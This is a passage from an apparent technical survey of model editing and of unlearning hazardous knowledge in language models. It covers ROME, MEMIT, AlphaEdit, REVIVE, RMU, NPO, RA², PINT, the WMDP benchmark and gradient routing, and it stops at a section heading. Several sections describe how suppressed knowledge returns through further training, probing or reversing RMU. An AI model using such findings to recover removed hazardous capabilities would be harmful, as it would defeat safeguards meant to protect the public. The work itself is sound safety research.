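ROME requires the output for an edited key to match its target exactly, whereas MEMIT allows it to fall short. For one new key k*, let s = k*ᵀC⁻¹k*. MEMIT then moves the output a fraction s/(1 + s) of the way to the target, or 80% when s = 4. Falling short disturbs other keys less, but it also causes some edits to fail.

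### Protecting some inputs exactly

Both methods allow small changes in the outputs they are meant to preserve. Fang, Jiang and colleagues proposed a stricter rule for long sequences of edits in *AlphaEdit* (2024). AlphaEdit collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and restricts every update to their null space, the set of directions at right angles to all the protected keys. Such an update leaves the protected outputs unchanged. Few directions in a real layer are completely unused, so in practice the method also allows updates along directions with very little activity.

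In the two-dimensional example, the only direction at right angles to the bystander (0.6,0.8) is (0.8,−0.6). The update must therefore have the form D = a(0.8,−0.6) for some column vector a. To move the output for (1,0) by (−1,1), it needs 0.8a = (−1,1), so a = (−1.25,1.25) and

D = [[−1, 0.75], [1, −0.75]].

The bystander now stays exactly where it was, but protecting it has two drawbacks. The sum of the squared entries of D rises from 2 to 3.125, so the update's norm is 25% larger. The output for (0,1) also moves to (0.75,0.25), as the earlier example showed. ROME's edit would approach the same result if the bystander became ever more common in the sample.

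The size of the update depends on how much of the target key lies along the protected directions. If the target key has length one and its overlap with those directions is c, the smallest possible update grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − c²). This factor is 1.25 when c is 0.6 and 3.2 when c is 0.95. When c is 1, no exact edit exists. AlphaEdit penalises large updates, so its edits may fall short of the target value. Editing a fact whose key resembles the protected ones is therefore either difficult or damaging to whatever the method has left unprotected.

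### How the losses build up

Tests of editing methods used to check only the edited fact, its rewordings and a few neighbouring facts. Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, added eight general tasks, including school mathematics, summarising and dialogue. They edited GPT-2 XL and two Llama models with four methods. Scores fluctuated but tended to fall as edits accumulated. Inserting more facts in a single MEMIT update usually lowered scores too.

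Editing knowledge neurons reduced performance on every task to nearly zero after a single edit. This version of the method adds vectors to the neurons' output weights, so the result is not evidence about the effects of zeroing neurons, the much milder change used by Dai and colleagues.

Gu and colleagues attribute the side effects of editing to overfitting, in which each update changes more weights than necessary to store the new fact. Their remedy, RECT, keeps the entries of an update that are largest relative to the original weights and sets the rest to zero. It preserved over 94% of the editing performance and reduced the side effects, though later tests with more edits showed its limits.

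Besides the slow decline, certain single ROME edits destroyed the model at once. In *Rebuilding ROME*, also from 2024, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli traced these sudden collapses to the published code. The key k* appears several times in the formula, and the code used the averaged key in some places and the key from the bare prompt in others. The denominator k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is always positive when the two keys are the same, but it can come close to zero when they differ, and a denominator 100 times too small makes the update 100 times too large. Their corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key throughout, and it no longer collapsed suddenly in long sequences of edits. The correction does not change how the formula treats other keys, so small losses can still accumulate.

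### The strongest directions in a weight matrix

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked a slower collapse in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*. They used MEMIT to insert 2,000 CounterFact facts into LLaMA3-8B in 20 rounds of 100. Editing success and general ability held steady at first, fell rapidly after about round 10, and were almost entirely gone by round 20.

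Their explanation uses the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum:

W = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each term takes the component of the input along an input direction q, multiplies it by σ, and gives the result along an output direction p. The input directions are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions. The multipliers, called singular values, are ordered from largest to smallest, and the terms with the largest values are called dominant.

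Zhang and colleagues rebuilt feed-forward matrices from only the first few terms, which make up 5% of the sum of singular values. The model kept about 63% of its score on four tasks from the GLUE language benchmark. Each task has only two or three possible answers, so guessing may account for part of that score. Zhang and colleagues also added random changes of equal size to different groups of directions. Changes to the dominant directions did far more harm than changes to the weak ones.

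During the 20 rounds of editing, the dominant directions gradually rotated until they were almost at right angles to their original positions. This rotation could have caused the collapse, but the timing fits imperfectly. Performance fell rapidly after round 10, while the overall similarity of the dominant part of the matrix dropped sharply only after about round 15. The rotation could also be a sign of updates that had already become too large.

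### The REVIVE filter

Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation by preventing the rotation. Their method, REVIVE, takes the update D from any editing method and filters it before applying it:

1. Compute the singular directions of the current weight matrix.
2. Mark the dominant terms, those that make up the first 10% of the sum of singular values.
3. Rewrite the update as a sum of terms αᵢⱼpᵢqⱼᵀ, where αᵢⱼ = pᵢᵀDqⱼ.
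4. Set αᵢⱼ to zero if either its input direction or its output direction is dominant.

For example, a matrix might have 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the first direction is protected, the filter changes an update of [[−1, 2], [3, 4]] to [[0, 0], [0, 4]]. It can delete most of an edit in a matrix this small, but a real matrix has thousands of weak directions that can carry the new fact.

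These are the results for LLaMA3-8B on CounterFact, in per cent:

| Version | Edits | New answer preferred | Same, on reworded prompts | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 89.7 |
| MEMIT | 10,000 | 62.3 | 55.0 | 48.1 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 10,000 | 95.6 | 84.6 | 62.2 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 20,000 | 91.9 | 79.7 | 56.9 |

The REVIVE filter also preserved general ability. Without it, MEMIT and RECT scored almost zero on GLUE after 3,000 edits, and AlphaEdit collapsed after 8,000. The versions with REVIVE still had about 86% of their original score on average after 10,000 edits.

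Scores on neighbouring facts were much lower. Each test question compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model that had lost all knowledge of the subject would score near 50%. MEMIT with REVIVE lost most of its advantage over guessing in the first 10,000 edits and more in the next 10,000. Protecting more of the matrix preserves more neighbouring facts, but fewer edits succeed. With a 30% threshold instead of 10%, the model scored 71.9% on neighbouring facts after 10,000 edits, while the share of new answers it preferred fell to 88.9%.

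A comparison with DeltaEdit, which keeps each new update at right angles to the directions of earlier ones, shows the same weakness. After 3,000 single edits, DeltaEdit had changed 98.6% of the targeted answers and kept 78.7% of the neighbouring facts, while AlphaEdit with REVIVE had changed 99.4% and kept 64.4%. However, DeltaEdit's edits carried over to fewer reworded prompts (83.2% against 93.5%).

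REVIVE's success is better evidence for the role of dominant directions than the rotation alone, but it isn't conclusive, because the filter also keeps the weights from growing. In one layer of GPT-J, 10,000 MEMIT edits raised the size of the weight matrix from 106 to 20,947, but only to 163 with REVIVE. Limiting size alone doesn't seem to be enough, since PRUNE, a method that caps the largest singular values of the updates, failed almost as badly as plain MEMIT.

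Confining every edit to weak singular directions could damage arithmetic and the recall of rare facts. In their work on memorised text, Merullo and colleagues found that both relied heavily on directions of low curvature, which differ from weak singular directions but may overlap with them. Among the general tests for REVIVE, only MMLU includes mathematics questions, and its average score could hide a loss in mathematics.

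### Twenty-five edits or ten thousand

Singh's preprint of August 2026 appears to contradict this account of MEMIT. It describes ROME as collapsing under repeated edits and MEMIT as stable. The tests differ in several ways:

| Source and method | Model | Number of edits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, ROME | GPT-2 XL and GPT-J | 25 | Earlier edits and unrelated answers all lost |
| Singh, MEMIT | GPT-J | Not stated | No loss of either |
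| Zhang and colleagues, MEMIT | LLaMA3-8B | 2,000 | Stable to about 1,000, then near-total collapse |
| Zhang and colleagues, MEMIT | GPT-J | 10,000 | Edits succeed about as often as chance |

The last row shows that GPT-J can fail too. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, it preferred the new answer in 54% of cases on CounterFact and gave the right answer to 0.1% of questions on another set of facts. The number of edits is therefore the most likely reason for the disagreement. Even LLaMA3-8B appeared undamaged for the first 1,000 edits with MEMIT, whereas the models that Singh edited with ROME had failed by the 25th edit.

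Singh checked whether earlier edits survived and whether unrelated answers stayed the same, but did not test general abilities. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli gave GPT-J up to 2,000 MEMIT edits one at a time. The model's accuracy on neighbouring facts declined continuously, though it forgot just over a third as many earlier edits as it did with ROME.

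Singh's figures for ROME call for some caution. In his CounterFact results for GPT-2 XL, ROME succeeded 20% of the time and preserved no neighbouring facts, whereas Meng and colleagues reported 100% and 75% for the same model and dataset. A fault in Singh's set-up may have made ROME collapse sooner on that model. On GPT-J, his single ROME edits worked 99% of the time, so the failure by 25 edits is more informative. He does not mention r-ROME, which might have withstood more edits.

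### Does it help to know where a fact is?

ROME edits the layers that causal tracing identifies on average, such as layer 6 in GPT-J. Hase, Bansal and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that tracing an individual fact gave almost no help in choosing which layer to edit. Edits often worked equally well in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact, although some layers were better for editing than others. In one variant of the task, tracing results predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

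This result is possible because the layers all add to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can outweigh a fact that another layer supplies. A successful edit shows that the editor controls the answer, but the old fact may still be in the network. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle layers could store a given fact.

The difference between outweighing a fact and erasing it matters to anyone who wants to remove knowledge. Guo and colleagues took this up in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (ICML 2025), which compared two kinds of localisation. One looks for the parts whose activity most affects the final answer, as causal tracing does. The other looks for the parts that perform a known step in recalling facts, the lookup that adds a subject's attributes to the residual stream.

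They then trained only the chosen parts to forget or replace sports facts and facts from the CounterFact dataset. Training the lookup parts made the change hold up better when the question was asked in another form, made the old facts harder to relearn, and did less damage to the model's other abilities.

Hase and colleagues tested whether an edit changed the model's answer, while Guo and colleagues tested whether the old knowledge could still be recovered. Causal tracing can be a poor guide to changing an answer even if another kind of localisation helps prevent the old knowledge from being recovered. However, Guo and colleagues' approach requires understanding how the model recalls the kind of fact in question, and nobody yet has a comparable account of most other behaviour.

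A third option is to learn which layers to edit. In *HiEdit*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained one small network to choose the layers for each edit and another to compute the change. This outperformed RLEdit, a similar method that doesn't choose layers, by 8.5% on average while altering half as many layers per edit. The choice of layers can therefore matter, even if causal tracing is the wrong way to make it. Part of the gain also comes from changing fewer weights, so a fair test would compare the learned choice with a random choice of equally few layers.

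### Editing a fact into a refusal

An editor normally replaces one answer with another. *Editing as Unlearning*, a 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, proposes using a refusal as the new answer, so that the model answers a question about a forgotten fact with a reply such as "I don't know". Li and colleagues compared five editing methods with established unlearning methods. AlphaEdit and another editor, WISE, were strong competitors, especially on facts from a model's original training, and produced natural-sounding refusals. ROME and MEMIT handled longer lists of facts better after the researchers merged several questions into one edit.

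Of the two best editors, AlphaEdit changes the model's own weights, while WISE keeps its edits in a side memory and decides for each prompt whether to use it. WISE therefore leaves the fact in the original weights, and anyone with a copy of the model can switch the side memory off. Its good scores are evidence that a developer can suppress an answer, but not that the network has lost the knowledge.

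It may also be possible to bypass refusals created with AlphaEdit. ROME and MEMIT edits work in only one direction. Changing what follows "Tim Cook is CEO of" does not change what follows "The CEO of Apple is". AlphaEdit uses the same kind of key, so if an edit makes the model refuse to give a person's telephone number, a prompt that begins with the number could still produce the name. Because the key represents the person, not the question, the refusal might also spread to harmless questions about the same person, as Singh's results for single edits suggest.

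A refusal also doesn't meet the formal standard for unlearning, because a model retrained without the fact would still guess. If a model refuses questions about one person but guesses about everyone else, users can tell whose data someone asked to remove. Editing a model to refuse suits a developer who runs it privately and has a short list of questions it should stop answering. Before releasing the weights, the developer would also need to test reversed questions and check whether further training brings the answers back.

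## Hazardous scientific knowledge

Knowledge that could help someone build a weapon is spread across a whole field and overlaps with ordinary biology, chemistry and computer science. A handful of questions can cover a fact about one person, but nobody can list every question about a hazardous field that a model should fail, so editing one answer at a time isn't enough. Researchers instead train the model further on technical papers from the field, usually with Wikipedia text as the retain set, and then test what knowledge remains.

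### The WMDP test

Most studies of removing hazardous knowledge use the same test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It is a set of four-option questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity (4,157 in one version). To keep the most sensitive material out of a public test, the questions cover knowledge that leads up to that material, is closely related to it or forms one component of it.

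Guessing gives a score of 25%. The biology part has 1,273 questions, so the sampling error near that level is about 1.2 points, and a score of 27% is hard to distinguish from guessing. Li and colleagues infer from a low score that a model probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack. They don't infer from a high score that a model could help, because it may know the facts and still be unable to combine them into a working plan.

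A score at chance shows only that the model no longer picks the right letter on these questions. It may have lost the knowledge, or it may have lost the ability to handle lettered options, as seems to have happened when Bair and colleagues ablated a single attention head. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) reports a similar problem in Gemma-2B with RMU, the best-known removal method. The model answered "A" to 62% of the questions after RMU, compared with 25% before. A model that always answered "A" would score about 25% whatever it knew. A score far below 25% would indicate that the model still has the knowledge, because it has to recognise the right answer to avoid it so often.

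The test can also overstate what a model knew before removal. Gemma-2B answered 44.0% of the biology questions correctly, but only 13.5% of all the questions correctly in every one of the 24 possible orders of the options. Farrell and colleagues tested removal only on that 13.5%, so a lower score afterwards is unlikely to be due to lost lucky guesses.

### Pushing probabilities down

Gradient ascent, the oldest of the training methods, minimises

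the average of log p over the forget set,

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the hazardous text. Ordinary training minimises −log p, which reaches a floor of zero when p is 1. Reversing the sign removes the floor, because log p falls without limit as p approaches zero. Each halving of p lowers the loss by 0.69, whether p goes from 0.5 to 0.25 or from one in a million to one in two million. The first halving can change what the model writes. The second makes no practical difference, but training pursues it just as hard and disturbs shared weights in the process.

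The push gets stronger as the method succeeds in lowering the token's probability, p. Its effect on the token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, which rises from 0.5 when p is 0.5 to 0.999 when p is 0.001. In ordinary training, the same factor approaches 0 as p approaches 1, so learning slows down by itself.

Gradient difference adds a retain term. It minimises

(loss on the retain set) − (loss on the forget set),

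where each loss is the average of −log p. The retain loss can't fall below zero, while the subtracted loss can grow forever, so the total still has no floor. The retain term corrects damage as it appears, but someone has to decide when to stop.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) builds the brake into the forget term. It takes the DPO loss used against toxic text and drops the preferred answer, which leaves

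(2/β) × log(1 + (π/π₀)^β).

Here π is the probability of an unwanted answer under the model in training and π₀ its probability under the original model. The loss falls to zero, and no further, as π approaches zero. With r = π/π₀, each step equals a gradient ascent step multiplied by

2r^β / (1 + r^β).

NPO's multiplier starts at 1, so the method begins as gradient ascent. Once the answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, the multiplier is 0.02 if β is 1, but 0.77 if β is 0.1. A small β therefore removes most of the protection that the shrinking multiplier provides.

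### Sending internal states off course

RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) ignores the output probabilities and works on the residual stream at a chosen layer. Li and colleagues introduced it along with the benchmark, and one version of their paper calls it CUT. It minimises

(average of ‖h − cu‖² on hazardous text) + α × (average of ‖h − h₀‖² on retain text).

The vector h is the internal state at a token, h₀ is the state that the original model would have had there, and ‖ ‖² means squared length. The direction u is a unit vector that the experimenter draws at random and then keeps fixed. The number c sets how far along u the states should go. Later layers can't recover the knowledge from the large, meaningless vector they receive.

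*Forget What Comes Next* (Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk, 2026) splits the first term of the loss into the squared distance between the average hazardous state and the target cu, and the spread of the states around their average. If two states lie at 3 and 5 on a line and the target is at 10, the average squared distance to the target is (49 + 25)/2 = 37. The distance from their average, 4, to the target contributes 36, and the spread contributes 1. The loss reaches zero only when every hazardous token produces the same state, which leaves the later layers with no information to distinguish those tokens.

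Li and colleagues reported that the method greatly lowered WMDP scores and mostly preserved MMLU scores and conversation. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, ran it again on Zephyr-7B, an older open model, alongside the two gradient methods. The figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 | 34.8 |
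| Gradient ascent | 27.3 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 27.6 | 28.9 | 50.8 | 0.0 |
| RMU | 28.6 | 26.6 | 56.5 | 34.5 |

All three methods brought both hazard scores close to chance, so their side effects can be compared fairly. MMLU scores fell by 1.6 points with RMU, by 7.3 points with gradient difference, and to nearly chance with gradient ascent. The gradient difference model was much more damaged than its MMLU score suggests. It scored zero on truthfulness, and when Ling and colleagues had it write out answers to modified MMLU questions, the text had no overlap with the right answers.

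RMU caused a small loss in Zephyr but a larger one in a newer model, Qwen3-8B, where it lowered MMLU from 72.9% to 57.3%. The biology score fell only to 36.3%. RMU's layer and strength have to be adjusted for each model, so better settings might do less harm.

The losses can be far larger on knowledge close to the target. Shkabrii and colleagues taught a small Llama model the occupations and university majors of 1,024 invented people, then tried to remove the occupations of 256 of them while keeping the majors. RMU reduced accuracy on the occupations to near chance, but accuracy on the majors also fell, from 99% to 19%, even after a search over layers and settings. A collapse of all the states towards one point would produce this result, because the same name leads to both facts. Hazardous and ordinary virology also share many names.

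The direction u can represent a concept instead of being random. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a multiple of a direction for truthfulness to Zephyr's states on hazardous text. The model's combined score on WMDP biology and cybersecurity fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, close to the 25.6% from a random direction. The model also became more truthful on a separate test, a side effect that neither WMDP nor MMLU would reveal.

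After adding the truthfulness direction, Dang and colleagues imitated an ablation by training the model to produce states with no component along it. Accuracy on WMDP fell only to 32.9%, while MMLU fell from 58.4% to 52.0%, compared with 54.9% when they had added the direction. Removing a random direction left WMDP at 50.2%. These results suggest that misdirection works largely by disturbing the states, whatever the direction, but they don't test ablation of hazardous knowledge itself, because neither direction represents that knowledge.

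### Ablating the features of a sparse autoencoder

If researchers could find directions that stand for hazardous topics, they could ablate those and leave the rest of the state alone. Sparse autoencoders are the main tool for finding them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that rewrites an internal state x as a sum

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction from a large dictionary, each f is a number that measures how strongly that direction is present, and b is a constant vector. Training makes the sum match x while keeping nearly all the f at zero. A direction and its number make up a feature. Many features each respond to a single recognisable topic, unlike most neurons. One autoencoder that Farrell and colleagues used had about 16,000 features, of which about 59 were active on a typical token.

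They chose the features to switch off in three steps:

1. Measure how often each feature is active on hazardous papers and on Wikipedia text.
2. Discard the features that are active on more than about 1% of the Wikipedia tokens.
3. Rank the rest by how often they are active on the hazardous papers, and take the top 10, 20 or 50.

Farrell and colleagues tested how one feature, which responded to text about evolution and natural selection, affected Gemma-2B's answer to a question on that subject. Ablation in the strict sense, which sets the feature to zero, left the probability of the right answer above 0.99. They then forced the feature to a negative value wherever it was active. Little changed down to −5, but the right answer began to lose probability at around −10, and by −20 the model gave a wrong answer a probability above 0.99. It answered incorrectly in 19 of the 24 orders of the options.

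Forcing a feature to a negative value changes the model's internal state much more than ablating it. If a feature has an activation of 5, ablation moves the internal state by 5 units along the feature's direction, whereas setting it to −20 moves the state by 25. The successful version therefore resembles RMU, with the difference that the autoencoder determines which tokens are disturbed. Farrell and colleagues tested this by replacing the features' directions with random ones. Removal became much weaker in Gemma-2-2B, so the directions mattered there, but random directions worked just as well in the older Gemma-2B.

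Farrell and colleagues compared their method, which intervenes on autoencoder features, with RMU on Gemma-2-2B. They tried three values for each of RMU's three main settings and plotted the removal of hazardous knowledge against damage to other capabilities. At similar levels of removal, the feature method did more damage to performance on multiple-choice questions from unrelated subjects, such as American history and geography, but raised the loss on ordinary web text less. They claim minimal side effects only outside biology, and this comparison did not measure damage to harmless biology knowledge, the most likely kind. They concluded that the approach could not succeed without major changes to either the autoencoders or the way of intervening.

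Later researchers changed both. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) has a more favourable verdict in its title. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the features to guide the unlearning of internal states, and *Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses contrastive autoencoders. A method of this kind would overturn the 2024 result only if it beat RMU at equal removal and kept knowledge of harmless biology intact. Any version that acts only while the model runs, as *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) proposes, also leaves the hazardous knowledge in the weights. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method.

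### What recent comparisons add

The choice between gradient difference and NPO depends heavily on how far each one goes. Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, applied both to two models with 8 billion weights, using TOFU's invented authors instead of hazardous science. These are the falls in word overlap with the right answers, in percentage points:

| Model and method | Forget set | Retain set |
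|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient difference | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NPO | 22.8 | 15.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, gradient difference | 22.7 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 21.7 | 18.7 |

The Llama results don't show which method is better. Gradient difference did little damage but also removed little, and we don't know how much damage it would have done if it had removed 22.8 points. In Qwen, the two methods removed almost the same amount, and gradient difference did clearly less harm. The brake in NPO's loss evidently doesn't guarantee a better trade-off, although NPO did better in Wang and colleagues' earlier comparison at equal retention.

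Lin and colleagues also found that a forget score can rise again without any change to the weights. A third method, which pairs gradient ascent with a KL penalty on the retain set, had lowered Qwen's forget score to 16.8%. The score rose to 30.1% when they gave the model a store of written memories to consult, although they report that the store held no record of the forgotten authors. The memories may have helped the model recall the answers, or only phrase its replies more like the reference.

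Shkabrii and colleagues made a fairer comparison by tuning seven methods over about 2,400 settings and comparing whole curves of removal against utility. Their own method, PINT, starts from the observation that a model can recite a text only if its internal states carry information about the next token. It minimises a measure of that dependence,

trace(KHLH) / m²,

over m token positions. K is a table of how similar the final-layer states at each pair of positions are, L records which pairs have the same next token, and H subtracts the averages from the tables. The result is large when similar states tend to come before the same token. A retain term like RMU's keeps the states on other text where they were.

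This measure would be zero if every state were identical, as RMU requires. It can also be zero while the states still differ, so PINT is less likely to destroy neighbouring knowledge. In the test with invented people, PINT reduced accuracy on the occupations to near chance and kept 97% accuracy on the majors. Across eight benchmarks, including WMDP biology and cybersecurity, the average area under its curves was 0.95, where 1 means full removal with no loss of other capabilities. No other method averaged more than 0.90.

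PINT also worked on a much larger model, Llama-3-70B, where it lowered the WMDP cybersecurity score from 53.0% to 27.6%, while MMLU fell only from 75.2% to 75.0%. Performance in computer security could still have fallen without much effect on the MMLU average.

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports another method that improves on RMU, using null-space projection as AlphaEdit does. Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5 scored lower on biology and cybersecurity with this method than with RMU, and slightly higher on MMLU.

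### Harmless questions next to the forgotten subject

An MMLU question usually arrives alone, whereas a real request may mention a hazardous topic and ask for something harmless. Ling and colleagues tested this in two ways. They inserted hazard-related content into ordinary MMLU questions, and they placed a WMDP question in front of an MMLU one. Only the answer to the harmless question counted. These are the results for Zephyr-7B, in per cent:

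| Model | MMLU alone | With hazard-related content | After a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.1 | 61.1 | 55.9 |
| RMU | 56.5 | 52.6 | 29.5 |
| RMU-LAT, RMU with adversarial training | 57.5 | 46.7 | 24.5 |
| RA² | 56.6 | 56.9 | 42.2 |

RMU-LAT has the best ordinary MMLU score of the three edited models but the worst scores on both harder tests. After a WMDP question, RMU lost about 85% of the original model's margin over guessing. In one example, the RMU model correctly answered which pigment makes plants green when it saw the question alone, but wrote "This is a saaaa" when the question followed a preface that mentioned biosecurity.

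RMU lowered the model's score by 8.5 points on the milder test, compared with 1.6 points on ordinary MMLU. A developer might accept errors straight after a weapons question, but this loss is harder to dismiss because harmless documents about public health or laboratory safety contain the same vocabulary as the test.

RA² (Retain-Anchored Attraction), the method that Ling and colleagues propose, changes where the hazardous states go. It keeps 5,000 sample states from harmless text, called anchors. For each hazardous token it finds the three nearest anchors and minimises

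the weighted average of 1 − cos(h, anchor),

where cos is 1 when two vectors point the same way and nearer anchors get more weight. A second term holds the states on retain text in place one layer higher up. Hazardous text thus ends up in states that the later layers can process, instead of at a distant random point.

The best evidence for this idea comes from a test in which Ling and colleagues pushed the hazardous states away from the anchors and kept everything else in RA² the same. Repulsion and attraction gave nearly the same scores on the usual tests, with 29.5% and 29.3% on WMDP biology and 57.1% and 56.6% on ordinary MMLU. On harmless MMLU questions asked after a WMDP question, however, the score was 24.0% with repulsion and 43.0% with attraction, a difference of 19 points. RA² reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, since it still loses almost half of the margin over guessing in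 that test.

### Knowledge that survives without its name

Removal methods can also fail because the model still uses the knowledge in its reasoning, even though it fails direct questions. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tests for this with questions about public figures. Each question describes a person without naming them and asks which of several other facts is true of the same person. Maharjan and Liu trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B to forget Elon Musk, then tested them on questions that the original models had answered correctly.

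Qwen still answered 58% of these questions after gradient ascent, 65% after NPO and 69% after gradient difference (the last two with an added KL term). Its written reasoning named Musk in about nine out of ten cases. Its answers depended partly on naming the person, since accuracy on 50 questions fell from 100% to 63% when Maharjan and Liu told a Qwen model not to mention the person's name in its reasoning.

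Llama's scores fell to between 35% and 40%, but much of the drop came from general damage to the model. Its perplexity on other text rose from 4.7 to between 27 and 82, and its accuracy on questions about other people fell to roughly half or less. Maharjan and Liu accepted any setting that kept this perplexity below 100, a generous limit given the original 4.7.

They call the pattern an illusion of forgetting. For Qwen, though, two of the three methods barely removed the direct answers. Word overlap on direct questions fell only from 0.31 to 0.27 after gradient ascent and to 0.28 after gradient difference, although the correct answers became far less probable. NPO lowered the overlap to 0.11, so it is a clearer example of knowledge that disappears from direct answers but survives in reasoning.

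Maharjan and Liu's work on forgetting people suggests that a model might fail every WMDP question and still use the hazardous knowledge when a request describes a problem without naming it. They did not test hazardous science, and a famous person is probably much harder to forget than a specialised technique, because the training data mention that person so often. But when they used NPO on obscure people, the models still chose the right facts 60% to 90% of the time, although they never wrote the forgotten names.

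### How much comes back after further training

Li and colleagues reported that neither adversarial prompts nor simple probes of the model's internal state could recover the knowledge RMU had removed. According to Farrell and colleagues, Arditi and Chughtai recovered a significant fraction of that knowledge from an RMU model within months by reversing part of the disturbance RMU had introduced.

Deeb and Roger (2024) measured how much unlearned knowledge returns after further training. They used three sets of facts that models had learned in their original training, including material from WMDP, and tested the models only on facts left out of the further training. After that training, no unlearning method they tried came close to halving the original accuracy, even when applied strongly enough to begin seriously damaging the model.

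A model might quickly relearn knowledge that was really removed, because it could infer what is missing from related knowledge it still has. But Deeb and Roger chose facts that shouldn't help anyone guess one another, so most of the answers that returned must already have been in the weights. Whether the knowledge was really removed hardly matters to somebody deciding whether to publish a model, since removal offers little protection if anyone can reverse it.

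The result was different for a fourth set of facts, invented birthdays that the models had learned by fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger first reported that these came back too, but their data contained duplicate names with different dates. When they corrected this, the birthdays did not return. Facts added to a finished model may therefore be easier to delete than facts from its original training, or random dates may be easier to delete than facts with many connections. Either way, success in removing facts about TOFU's invented authors or invented people's occupations is weak evidence that a method can remove hazardous science, which models learn in their original training.

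Newer results are mixed. In Qian and colleagues' 2026 tests, most of the facts that RMU had suppressed in Llama came back. RA² did better when Ling and colleagues rounded the model's weights to fewer digits, with the WMDP biology score staying between 29% and 30% and the cybersecurity score rising by at most two points. Shkabrii and colleagues trained probes on harmless text to predict the next token from a model's internal states. The probes recovered fewer forgotten tokens from PINT than from any rival method, though the test used facts about invented authors rather than hazardous knowledge. Rounding and probing are milder tests than further training, so passing them doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

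Hiding knowledge can leave other capabilities almost intact, as Li, Sun and Weng's filter for programming and mathematics did. When RMU lowers a model's score by 1.6 points and most of the knowledge can return, the 1.6 points measure only the loss from blocking access to that knowledge. Deleting it could cause a much larger loss, because deletion would have to change weights that also serve ordinary microbiology and network security. That loss cannot be measured on a model that still has the knowledge.

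Li and colleagues suggest giving the public an unlearned model and approved researchers the original. If the company keeps both sets of weights private, ordinary users benefit from how little general capability the unlearned model loses. A developer who plans to release the weights gains little from this unless the hazard scores also stay low after further training, which is one reason to filter the training data instead.

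## Capabilities confined during training so that they can be deleted

Hazardous knowledge is hard to remove from a finished network partly because ordinary training stores it in weights that also serve harmless subjects. A developer can instead train the model so that only a small, known set of weights learns from hazardous text. Ablating those weights afterwards should do little damage to the model's other capabilities, and the developer does not have to search for the right neurons, as they would when pruning a finished model.

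### Gradient routing step by step

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, control which parts of a network learn from which examples. Training normally measures the error at the output and works backwards to find how much each part contributed to it. The error signal that reaches a part v is the sum, over all the parts u that receive v's output, of

(signal at u) × (rate at which u changes with v).

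Gradient routing multiplies each of these terms by a number α that depends on the example. If α is 1, training proceeds as usual. If α is 0, the signal stops there, and the weights behind that point learn nothing from the example by that route. α affects only the learning, not the network's output on the example.

Cloud and colleagues first tried to remove one subject from a transformer with 28 million weights that wrote children's stories:

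1. **Label.** Put every story that contains a word such as "tree" or "forest" in the forget set. These made up 20% of the stories.
2. **Expand.** Add new neurons to a few chosen layers.
3. **Route.** Train the whole model from scratch. On selected tokens in the labelled stories, reduce the learning rate of the original parts of those layers to zero or even below, so that the new neurons do most of the learning.
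4. **Ablate.** Delete the new neurons.
5. **Repair.** Train very briefly on the retain set to correct the damage from the deletion.

When every forest story was labelled, a model trained without those stories was the most resistant to relearning. After Cloud and colleagues adjusted for the general damage gradient routing caused, it did about as well as RMU. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the capability than leaving out the labelled stories did. However, it worsened the model's score on the other stories, and the score got worse as more text was routed.

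They then trained a model with 700 million weights and routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. The table shows how much the loss rose compared with the model before deletion. For the last column, they repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text and then retrained it on two hazardous documents.

| Text | After deletion | After repair and relearning |
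|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Hazardous biology, without the 20 routed tokens | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Deletion alone harmed performance on ordinary text more than on hazardous biology, probably because the model had never operated without those neurons. The damage became selective only after the repair, so this is not evidence that ablation alone does little damage to other capabilities. The lasting effect was also modest, with perplexity ending about 20% higher on hazardous biology and 3% higher on web text.

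### Why unlabelled examples may follow the labelled ones

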